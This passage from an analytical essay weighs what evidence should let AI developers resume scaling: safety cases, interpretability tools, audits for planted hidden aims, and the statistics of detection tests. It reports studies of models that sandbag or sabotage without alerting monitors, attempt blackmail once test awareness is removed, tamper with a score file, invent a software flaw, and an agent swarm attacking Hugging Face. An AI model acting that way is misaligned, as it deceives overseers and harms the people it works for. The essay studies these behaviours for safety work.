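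Another part of the sketch deals with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers give the model the same task twice, telling it once that this is a test and once that it is talking to a real person and nobody is monitoring it. Each time, they strengthen a feature connected with truth, so that the model behaves as if it believed what it was told. A model that was hiding its abilities during tests would do better when it thought nobody was watching. If the model performs and behaves the same way both times, the developer has some evidence that its test results reflect its real abilities and behavior.

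To show that the method works, the developer tries it on three "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately made malign. The suspicious features must activate every time one of these models misbehaves and stay inactive when it behaves well. Switching the features off must also stop the misbehaviour, which would show that they help cause it.

The developer also promises never to train on the features it uses for monitoring, because a model trained to suppress its deception feature might learn to deceive without activating it.

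All the experimental results in the sketch are imaginary, and Anthropic wrote that none of the three sketches "fully succeeds" in addressing sabotage. It thought a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of a catastrophe, but did not say what the limit should be.

### What finding 30 flaws out of 30 would prove

A condition based on detecting planted flaws needs a pass mark, and even a perfect score is weaker evidence than most people would expect. Suppose researchers plant a flaw in each of 30 models and a detection method finds all 30. If the method has a probability *m* of missing a flaw of this kind, and the trials are independent, its chance of a perfect score is (1 − *m*)³⁰.

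The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which a perfect score would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *m*)³⁰ = 0.05

1 − *m* = the thirtieth root of 0.05 ≈ 0.905

*m* ≈ 0.095

So a method that misses almost one flaw in ten could still find all 30 with a bit of luck. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same upper bound on the miss rate. Getting the bound below 1% would take 299 planted flaws without a miss, and below 0.1% would take about 3,000. If the method misses one of the 30, the bound rises to 15%.

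Larch's condition was much weaker than this. A team that named nine out of ten hidden aims could have a true miss rate of up to 39%, and one that raised no false alarms about the ten untouched models could still have a false alarm rate of up to 26%. The sketch with three model organisms is weaker still. If the three were a random sample of all the ways a model can turn out malign, a method that succeeded with all three could still miss up to 63% of those ways.

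The test models would not be a random sample, which is a bigger problem than their small number. The bound covers only flaws like the planted ones, and more trials would tighten it without making those flaws more like natural ones. Testing a method on 30 models, each with a secret loyalty to some company, shows very little about how it would work on a model that developed a strange aim of its own during training. Thirty versions of one flaw, planted by one team in the same way, may also amount to only a few independent trials.

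*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that risk thresholds include adequate safety margins for uncertainty. For a detection test, that would at least mean basing the pass mark on the upper bound rather than the more favorable observed rate. Anthropic would need such a figure to show that it had met Amodei's detection target for 2027.

### A safety case for each training run

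OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September 2026, concerns the training process more than the finished model. Its guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of a model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

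The evidence would show that OpenAI had taken many precautions. Before a run, staff and AI agents would check the training data for tasks that reward cheating. During the run, OpenAI would track how often the model recognised that it was in a test and would set thresholds that block further progress. The automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, so that training would not teach the model to write reasoning that looks innocent. OpenAI would keep records of its agents' actions that nobody could alter, and a live monitor would alert a member of staff and pause the run if it detected something dangerous.

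Company staff would judge the case. Zvi lists the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist as the people who would approve a run, and he would like to add the board and members of the technical staff. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but that they still would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

By November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model has to pass at each stage, from research to employee use to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

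None of this requires anyone to understand the model. OpenAI writes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on isolated computers with no live internet access. Interpretability serves only as an alarm. Small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. A training run could pass its review even if nobody could explain the model, as long as the reviewers trusted the alarms and the isolation.

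That may be a sensible way to run an experiment, but it works only while the isolation holds. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI now says the incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits therefore makes reliable monitoring the first threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

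The guidelines also leave open who bears the burden of proof. Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by Zvi, complained that OpenAI's default position was that its reinforcement learning must go ahead and that it would try to minimise incidents. He thought the company should first guarantee that its agents would not interfere with anyone else's systems, and that any difficulty in doing so was OpenAI's problem. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly makes the developer responsible for explaining why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

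### Scientific consensus and public support

The condition for lifting the prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence applies to a whole field. The statement does not specify who would decide that there was enough scientific consensus and public support, or how.

It would be hard to agree on how to measure consensus. A survey organiser would have to decide who counts as a scientist in the field, how to treat the many experts who work for AI companies, and whether to require 70% agreement or 95%. The condition also doesn't specify what evidence should persuade the scientists. Presumably they would want the kind that Hubinger and Anthropic describe, so a larger group of judges would face the same technical problem.

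But the statement also covers the public's willingness to accept risk, which the technical conditions leave out. Even a very good safety case leaves some risk, and a laboratory can't show by experiment that the public accepts it. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI similarly thinks the decision to proceed with AI that improves itself without human involvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". The company also wants international standards to provide shared definitions of high-quality evidence, which suggests that developers don't have them yet.

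### How the conditions compare

| Condition | Stated in advance | Outsiders can check it | Hard to satisfy by optimising for the test | Valid for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's test of understanding | Aims only, no method | Yes, if a method exists | The main aim, so far unmet | Standard rises with capability |
| Anthropic's interpretability sketch | Detailed steps, no limit on risk | With access to the model's internals | Partly, through the ban on training on features | Developer must repeat the work |
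| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Precautions listed, standard still developing | Partly, through invited assessors | Partly, because graders can't see the reasoning | New review at each stage |
| Superintelligence statement | No measure of consensus | Yes, through surveys | No test to train on, but open to lobbying | Must cover systems nobody has built |

OpenAI has gone furthest in letting outsiders check its claims. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo, which studies deception in AI models, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that models do not do so under demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal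 use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

These claims are specific enough for Apollo to find one false, so they would work better as a release condition than a general promise of safety. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Zvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. To turn Apollo's work into a gate, OpenAI would also need a rule about what happens to training if Apollo finds a claim false.

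Repeated attempts weaken every technical test, even if the developer never trains on it. Suppose Larch trains five versions of its next model, all of them deceptive, and tests them with a method that misses 10% of deceptive models. The chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If Larch discards the versions that fail and releases one that passes, it has in effect selected a model for its ability to pass the test.

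Developers have good reason to try again after a model fails, since they may have fixed the problem. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more likely to proceed without permission. Zvi reports that the company hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. The next version may really be better aligned, but a rule should require new tests after each failure, or at least a record of how many versions failed before one passed.

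Producing a full case for a single model also takes a long time. When Anthropic wrote a pilot of the affirmative case that its policy then required, it said it had never prepared a complete one and knew of none from any other frontier developer. According to Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), the pilot took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The resulting 60-page report on Claude Opus 4 identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Bowman concluded that the usual approach, showing that a model is too weak to do harm, is aligned or is under control, was inadequate for the models of the time. Work on real deployments had also exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises missed.

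Later cases should go faster, because they can reuse much of the earlier work. But OpenAI was ready to consider releasing GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. If a case takes even two months, a developer that releases models this often will have to slow down or assume that what it learned about one model still holds for the next. A gate could make that assumption safer by limiting the increase in computing power between models. For instance, evidence about Larch 5 might count only towards a model trained with at most twice as much computing power.

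### False passes and false alarms

Any test of this kind can pass an unsafe model or hold back a safe one. Without a better test, the people who set the pass mark can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common.

Developers already accept many false alarms when the consequences are minor. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI adopted in August, staff who receive an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security reports that the system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. False alarms matter more in a release condition for the next generation of models, because one could cost the developer months of sales.

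A calculation shows how this affects a company's judgement. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would do 99 times as much damage as delaying a safe one. Holding a model back is then worthwhile, on average, whenever the chance that it is unsafe is more than 1%. But suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the damage from an unsafe model and all of the damage from a delay. Its threshold would then be about 9%, so it would want to release a model with a 5% chance of being unsafe, even though release would do more damage overall, on average, than delay.

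Delay also hurts other people, such as patients who might have benefited from a better model, and a fair calculation has to include them. But if a rival sells something similar, those patients lose little when one company waits, while the company may lose them as customers. Competition therefore makes a false alarm look worse to the company than it is for the world.

In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Beth Barnes describes two likely ways people might build a catastrophic model. They might wrongly think it is safe, or they might know it is risky but believe someone else is about to do something dangerous anyway. A good test would help with the first. It could also help with the second if it were specific enough for several developers to agree to, because each would then have less reason to fear the others were going ahead.

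David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, has also described this pressure from the inside. In an essay summarised in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that AI companies needed redundant protections like those of a nuclear power plant. A developer will sometimes hold a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But Altman described that as a normal business decision about a model that would not have been good for users, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that sold well and only might be dangerous.

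This is the main reason for having someone other than the developer judge the evidence. Newman and colleagues point out that food and medicine regulators do not let manufacturers be the sole judges of safety. They also doubt that joint industry bodies are independent, because the leading developers fund them almost entirely. An independent regulator would have its own bias, towards delay, because the public is more likely to blame it for approving a disaster than for holding up a useful product. A rule that sets the pass mark in advance restrains both the company and the regulator.

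### Is understanding too much to ask?

People rely on many things that nobody fully understands. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and scientists still disagree about how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. Regulators approve medicines mainly because trials show that they work and have tolerable side effects. A critic could fairly say that requiring full understanding holds AI to a standard that medicine could not meet, and might deny people useful models for ever.

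In September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to stop the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. His filing, which Zvi quotes, says that OpenAI admits to providing a service "without fully knowing how it works". Makers of anaesthetics don't fully know how their drugs work either.

Hubinger replies that releasing powerful systems without understanding them is "very far from the norm in any other industry", and Amodei calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The history of medicine suggests that both overstate the point. A stronger reply is that drug trials work for reasons that do not apply to AI models. A model like Astra might recognise that it is being tested and behave better until the test is over, which a drug can't do. Drug trials also test the same drug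 that goes on sale, whereas a scaling gate uses evidence about one model to permit the training of a stronger one.

This reply supports a more modest demand than full understanding. Researchers need to understand enough to rule out the dangerous failures that behavioural tests can't detect, such as a model that acts differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching. They don't need to know how it translates Portuguese. But the modest demand may be nearly as hard to meet as the full one. Researchers can find a hidden aim just by looking in the right place, but they may have to explain most of what goes on inside a model to show that it has none, and nobody knows how much would be enough.

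## How close is the research, and can its arrival be dated?

Since 2025 researchers have become better at finding aims that colleagues planted in a model, and they can now read some of a model's internal reasoning before it produces any text. But the newest models are also better at recognising tests, and their written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Nobody can measure how much work remains, so experts disagree about whether a reliable check is a year away, ten years away or out of reach.

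### Finding an aim that someone has planted

In the experiment that Amodei described, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the scoring system used in its training and to hide this aim. Four teams who didn't know about the aim then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is a good result for an early attempt, but it covers only one model, and the teams can't repeat the exercise now that they know the answer. If the four teams count as independent trials of one method, the calculation used for Larch's test shows that the true miss rate could be as high as 75%.

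Anthropic then gave the same model to an AI agent, which can start each attempt with no memory of the last. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent, which could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions it found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and it often fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and automatically combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

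Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, because testing on one model with one aim can't show which methods work in general. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing sources when a user asked about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a tougher method for half of them that also penalised answers that gave the behaviour away.

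The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time and succeeding if at least one was right. With only ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. Adding the most useful tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, another AI model wrote varied opening passages, the audited model continued them as plain text, and the auditor searched the results for clues without looking inside the model.

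Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did less well. For models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the tougher training, they lowered it by three to four points. Noisy results, which sent the auditor after false leads, probably explain part of this. One technique, which pushes a model's internal activity towards honesty, often made models admit to faults they did not have. The models that had learned from conversations and received the tougher training were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2%. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on these models.

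Sparse autoencoders, the networks at the centre of Anthropic's safety case sketch, gave little benefit overall. They helped the auditor identify one model's secret hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 without them, but two methods that need no access to the model's internals succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. Its features pointed clearly towards programming contests, but the auditor failed to infer the cheating from them. A gate should therefore test the whole investigation, since it can fail even when the interpretability tool works.

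A stronger auditor with more time might do much better than 58%, and Anthropic has better tools for its own models than outsiders have for Llama. But the test was easy in some ways. Wrong guesses weren't penalised and every model had something to find, so the results don't show how often the auditor would flag a harmless model. Narrow training of this kind also leaves clear traces, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that develops gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of their training methods produces models most like a future one with hidden behaviour.

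*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 test of a lighter version of the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar part in the company's real audits, then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly and put the probability that the saboteurs were trying to harm Anthropic above 97%.

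The agent on its own caught only one of the three. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but this evidence got lost when the agent combined thousands of them, because all five models also misbehaved in small, erratic ways. The sabotage was also overt. Treutlein and colleagues think a model that only made plausible mistakes would be much harder to catch, and that evaluation awareness might also let a saboteur escape detection.

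### Reading what a model does not write

Anthropic published a striking interpretability result in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to output, whether or not it outputs them.

A model works through its input in layers. Gurnee and colleagues made tiny changes to the activity at each layer, mathematically speaking, and calculated how each would alter the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the answers over a thousand texts to get one table of numbers for each layer:

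J = average of (∂ final activity / ∂ activity at this layer)

To read a new piece of activity, they multiply it by J and pass the result through the model's last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The averaging matters because a pattern that favours a word in one text may do so by accident, while one that favours it across a thousand texts probably stands for the concept.

These concepts affect how the model reasons. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside a model that was reading a Spanish text. When asked for the country's currency before the euro, the model answered with the franc instead of the peseta. But it kept writing in Spanish, because such routine work doesn't depend on the same representations.

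Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the model from the 2025 experiment. Training had taught that model that the scoring system had certain biases, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and that it should cater to them. Just before the model answered, "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even when the question was 17 times 23. They never appeared in a version without the hidden aim. This is good evidence that the lens can pick up a concealed aim on ordinary questions. But the researchers knew the aim, so they knew which two words to look for. A team that didn't know it would have had to notice them among words like "assistant" and "chat".

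The lens has also shown how evaluation awareness can distort a test. In one of Anthropic's older tests, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. But words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early on, and in 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the activity connected with 28 such words and word fragments, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

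If the runs were independent, 180 runs without blackmail put the upper bound on the blackmail rate at 1.7%. That calculation was sound, but it applied to a model that usually knew it was being tested. When the model no longer recognised the test, the rate was about four times that bound. It still refused in most of those runs, often because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test.

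Interpretability plays a smaller part in the assessments developers make before releasing a model. They report these in a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety test results. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to episodes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026. In one episode, the model failed to find a flaw in a program and invented one. "Panic" appeared in the lens's output as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared as it began to add the invented flaw, before its own text contained any such word. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that held the score, and "manipulation" appeared while it wrote the false numbers.

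Anyone reading those transcripts could see what the model had done. The lens added evidence that the model had acted deliberately, which helps people judge how serious an episode is. But these cases don't show that the lens would catch a model whose transcript looked clean. OpenAI mainly uses its readings of internal activity as alarms during training, so neither company's readings yet prove that a model is safe.

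Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens makes all misaligned reasoning visible. A model can do well-practised tasks without the representations the lens detects, and it might learn to misbehave just as automatically. The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and its top words sometimes make no sense. Dehaene and Naccache note that the representations it detects account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity at any layer. The lens therefore leaves most of the activity unexplained, although this figure doesn't measure how much of the model's reasoning remains hidden.

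The work also produced a small advance in alignment. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks and trained it to reflect on which principles applied. They later tested the model, without interruptions, on 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to write a progress report. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invention as real. When the researchers removed the concepts that the training had added, the score rose back to 0.22. A developer that used this technique widely would be training the representations that the lens reads, so it would have to check that the lens still read them accurately.

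### Newer models are harder to check

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds a test, based on the attack on Hugging Face, of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

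But OpenAI also found a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought, according to the system card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control than Sol had over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could hide deliberate underperformance and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors.

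OpenAI got these results mostly by telling the model to evade its monitors, which is different from finding a model that evades them without being told to. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Forkast reports that monitors that check only a model's actions, not its written reasoning, work better on Astra than on Sol. Such monitors are useful for stopping harm in progress, but give less warning about a model that is waiting for a better opportunity.

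Astra is also good at recognising tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research detected evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model was reasoning at length, and 80,000 Hours gives a similar figure, about half. 80,000 Hours also reports that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

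Astra may have scored perfectly on the test based on Hugging Face because better training taught it to stay within its permissions, or because it recognised the kind of situation OpenAI was likely to test after such a public failure. Both could be partly true. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* suggests that some of the improved behaviour may be a warning sign. As the blackmail experiment suggests, OpenAI could try to find out by removing Astra's recognition of the test and running the test again.

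The same author doubts OpenAI's claim that recurrent depth has little or nothing to do with why Astra became harder to monitor. Recurrent depth is a new technique in which a model repeats part of its internal computation before it writes the next token, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Forkast reports a warning from Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, that scaling up such hidden computation could destroy chain-of-thought monitoring. If he is right, researchers could lose the tool they use most because of one design change, however much progress they had made with it on earlier models.

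In the November post that proposes shared limits, OpenAI predicts that the main current methods of auditing alignment will degrade further with the next generation of models. It also expects models to become more aware of being tested and trained.

### The dispute over what interpretability can deliver

Amodei is optimistic because the field has overcome earlier obstacles quickly. When Anthropic began studying language models in 2021, most of the neurons its researchers examined responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Sparse autoencoders later separated these mixtures into features, and Amodei reports that the company found more than 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Researchers then began tracing circuits, the groups of features that carry out a step of reasoning. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates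 a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. A year before Amodei wrote, nobody could identify features on this scale or trace circuits in a large model.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, worked on the same methods and became less hopeful. He argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current lines of research, including interpretability, will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. He still thinks interpretability is worth funding as one layer of defence among several.

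*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues mainly that ruling deception out is much harder than finding it. It asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to be sure that the model isn't deceptive. A commenter replied that existing explanations capture no more than 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain.

Another commenter thought this standard was too high, and that a developer only has to know whether each generation of models is more or less deceptive than the last, because a nearly aligned model would help to make its successor better. That condition would be much easier to meet, but researchers would have to measure the trend with the same imperfect tools, and a generation that had become better at hiding its deception would look like an improvement.

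Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. His team accordingly gave up on reverse-engineering whole models and decided to choose problems on which it could measure success with existing models, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, in which simply adjusting a model's activity had worked better than more complicated methods. He also told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", small classifiers that learn to detect one property, such as a harmful request, from a model's internal activity. A probe can be useful even if nobody can explain the rest of the model.

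Nanda is still interested in new methods. His contribution to the commentary on the Jacobian lens independently replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model, so at least part of the result holds outside Anthropic.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is more sceptical about the mechanistic approach. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that large models are complex systems, and that nobody should expect to reduce billions of numbers to an explanation short enough for a person to follow. They preferred to study broad patterns in a model's activity without first explaining each part. The Jacobian lens lends some support to both sides, because it came from Anthropic's mechanistic research but works by averaging across a thousand texts and leaves most individual mechanisms unexplained.

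Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect most problems in a model, and Nanda doubts that anyone will get highly reliable results from systems far more intelligent than people. Both could be right. Scaling might resume within a year or two if it had to wait only for Amodei's goal, but it might never resume if it had to wait for the highly reliable results that Nanda doubts.

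### What happened to the dated targets

Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 is almost due. Whether Anthropic meets it will depend on what counts as "reliably" and "most", and his essay sets no threshold for either. The best method in AuditBench found 58% of the planted behaviours, which is a majority but too few to call reliable. Anthropic might have better results on its own models. Even so, the audit of the saboteurs needed an experienced human to catch models that weren't hiding.

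He separately bet that a dependable "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay he warned that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the research would probably come too late. He described progress in AI as impossible to stop at that time, but by September 2026 he was calling for developers to slow it down.

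OpenAI set an earlier and more ambitious target. In July 2023 it formed a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it for much of the work. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to new products.

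The Superalignment team's four-year deadline falls in July 2027, and OpenAI still can't fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The team lasted only ten months, so its end is little evidence of how hard the problem is. But it does show that a target date for research depends on the company continuing to fund the work, which a company under commercial pressure may not do.

OpenAI's November post is more cautious. Its example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, for which it gives no date.

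### Why partial progress does not give a date

Forecasting a date from past progress requires a consistent measure, a rate of improvement and a defined endpoint. Pretraining has at least the first two. For years, OpenAI has tracked log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text or code. On its main dataset, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. OpenAI can therefore predict roughly when it will reach 0.70, but not what a model will be able to do then.

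Interpretability has no equivalent. The success rates of 13%, 42% and 58% from the auditing experiments don't form a trend, because the first two come from one model with one hidden aim, while the third is an average over 56 other models with a different auditor and more generous scoring. The best available measure is probably the number of features found, but a forecast based on it depends heavily on unknowns. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million features would cover at most 3% of them. The table starts from those 30 million and compares two rates of discovery.

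| Features in the model | Share required | Years if the number found doubles annually | Years if researchers find 30 million more annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 1 billion | 99% | 5 | 32 |
| 10 billion | 50% | 7 | 166 |
| 10 billion | 99% | 8 | 329 |

The number of features found so far is consistent with every row of the table. Researchers can't infer from it how many features remain, what share of features a safety check would need, or how fast they will find the rest. More counting would eventually improve estimates of that speed, but the share needed depends on where a dangerous aim might be hidden. If it could be in a handful of rare features, finding even 99% of all features might not be enough.

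Features may also be the wrong thing to count, since a complete list would not explain how they work together. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and researchers had traced only a small number when he wrote. What researchers need to explain also changes as models grow, because larger models are more complicated and may reason in new ways.

Past progress has also been uneven. Anthropic's researchers were held up for some time because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. They and others then found that dictionary learning, an existing technique from signal processing, could help. Another discovery like that might come next month, or the next obstacle might last ten years, and we can't tell which from the number of features found so far.

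## Would a stop bring the milestone sooner?

A stop could bring the milestone sooner by freeing people and computers for safety work, but it would also deprive researchers of the stronger models that further training would have produced. If those models would have helped the research more than the extra people and computers, the stop would delay the milestone.

### The argument that research needs stronger models

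In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), written for an online debate about pausing AI, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would set back alignment research. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, she wrote, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they produced theory, philosophical arguments and a few toy experiments. By her account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, had since admitted that its efforts had failed. She thought some of this work might have done harm by spreading misleading ideas about how AI would behave. Progress came once researchers had large language models. For example, training on human ratings turned text predictors that were hard to control into helpful assistants. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which wrong ideas would persist because researchers could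 not refute them by experiment.

One reader replied that training on human ratings may only teach a model to play a nicer character. Most people who worried about alignment had always assumed that a capable AI would understand what people want, and feared it would be dangerous anyway. The reader also pointed out that the theorists' failure didn't show that the newer methods would work, since the problem might be too hard for either. This matters for a gate because stronger models may speed up a lot of useful research but not the kind that the release condition requires.

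Another participant thought developers might partly catch up with the old trend after a temporary pause. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but researchers would have less time to study the models that are probably most informative, the last ones before the dangerous models. A gate with a demanding release condition partly avoids this problem, unless its owners give up and lift it early.

Belrose's history is weaker evidence about a stop today than about one in 2019. The field was tiny then, so its lack of progress may not be due only to weak models. Researchers could also still study Astra and Claude during a stop in 2026. Belrose listed some useful alignment research among the possible effects of a global pause, but she gave it less weight than the dangers of enforcing one.

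She was right about 2023 in at least one respect. Much of what researchers now know about evaluation awareness, and about models that control what they write in their reasoning, comes from studying models that did not exist when she wrote. A stop at GPT-4 would have prevented those problems, but it would also have kept researchers from learning about them.

### How much existing models still have to teach

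Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023, but thinks the models have since become good enough to study. In his September essay, he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the extra time on alignment, interpretability, testing and "operational excellence", meaning fewer mistakes in how companies build and run their models.

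The Jacobian lens is evidence for his view, because Anthropic's researchers used it to make some of their most interesting findings in models that were already months old. The information had been in those models all along, but the researchers needed a new method to read it. Nobody knows how many similar discoveries could be made in models that companies already have.

Amodei wants extra time before models reach "critical levels of capability", but he doesn't predict that researchers would reach a milestone during a stop of a year or two. He writes that pacing does not mean halting training, and under his plan researchers would keep getting better models, only more slowly. He says the extra time could greatly reduce the risk but doesn't estimate by how much.

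The estimate depends on what kind of work remains. If most of the danger comes from careless training data, poor monitoring and weak security, a year or two of well-managed engineering could remove a large part of it. Zvi calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without explaining why he believes AI can be built safely. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rejects the timescale in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he does not expect anyone to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with help from AI systems.

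Lifland asks for more than Amodei promises. A developer might make the next model much safer in eighteen months and still not know how to make a superintelligent one safe. As in Amodei's disagreement with Nanda, the length of the stop would depend on which of these two achievements the milestone required.

### Which research a stop would block

Some safety research really does need a stronger model, but most of the work described so far does not.

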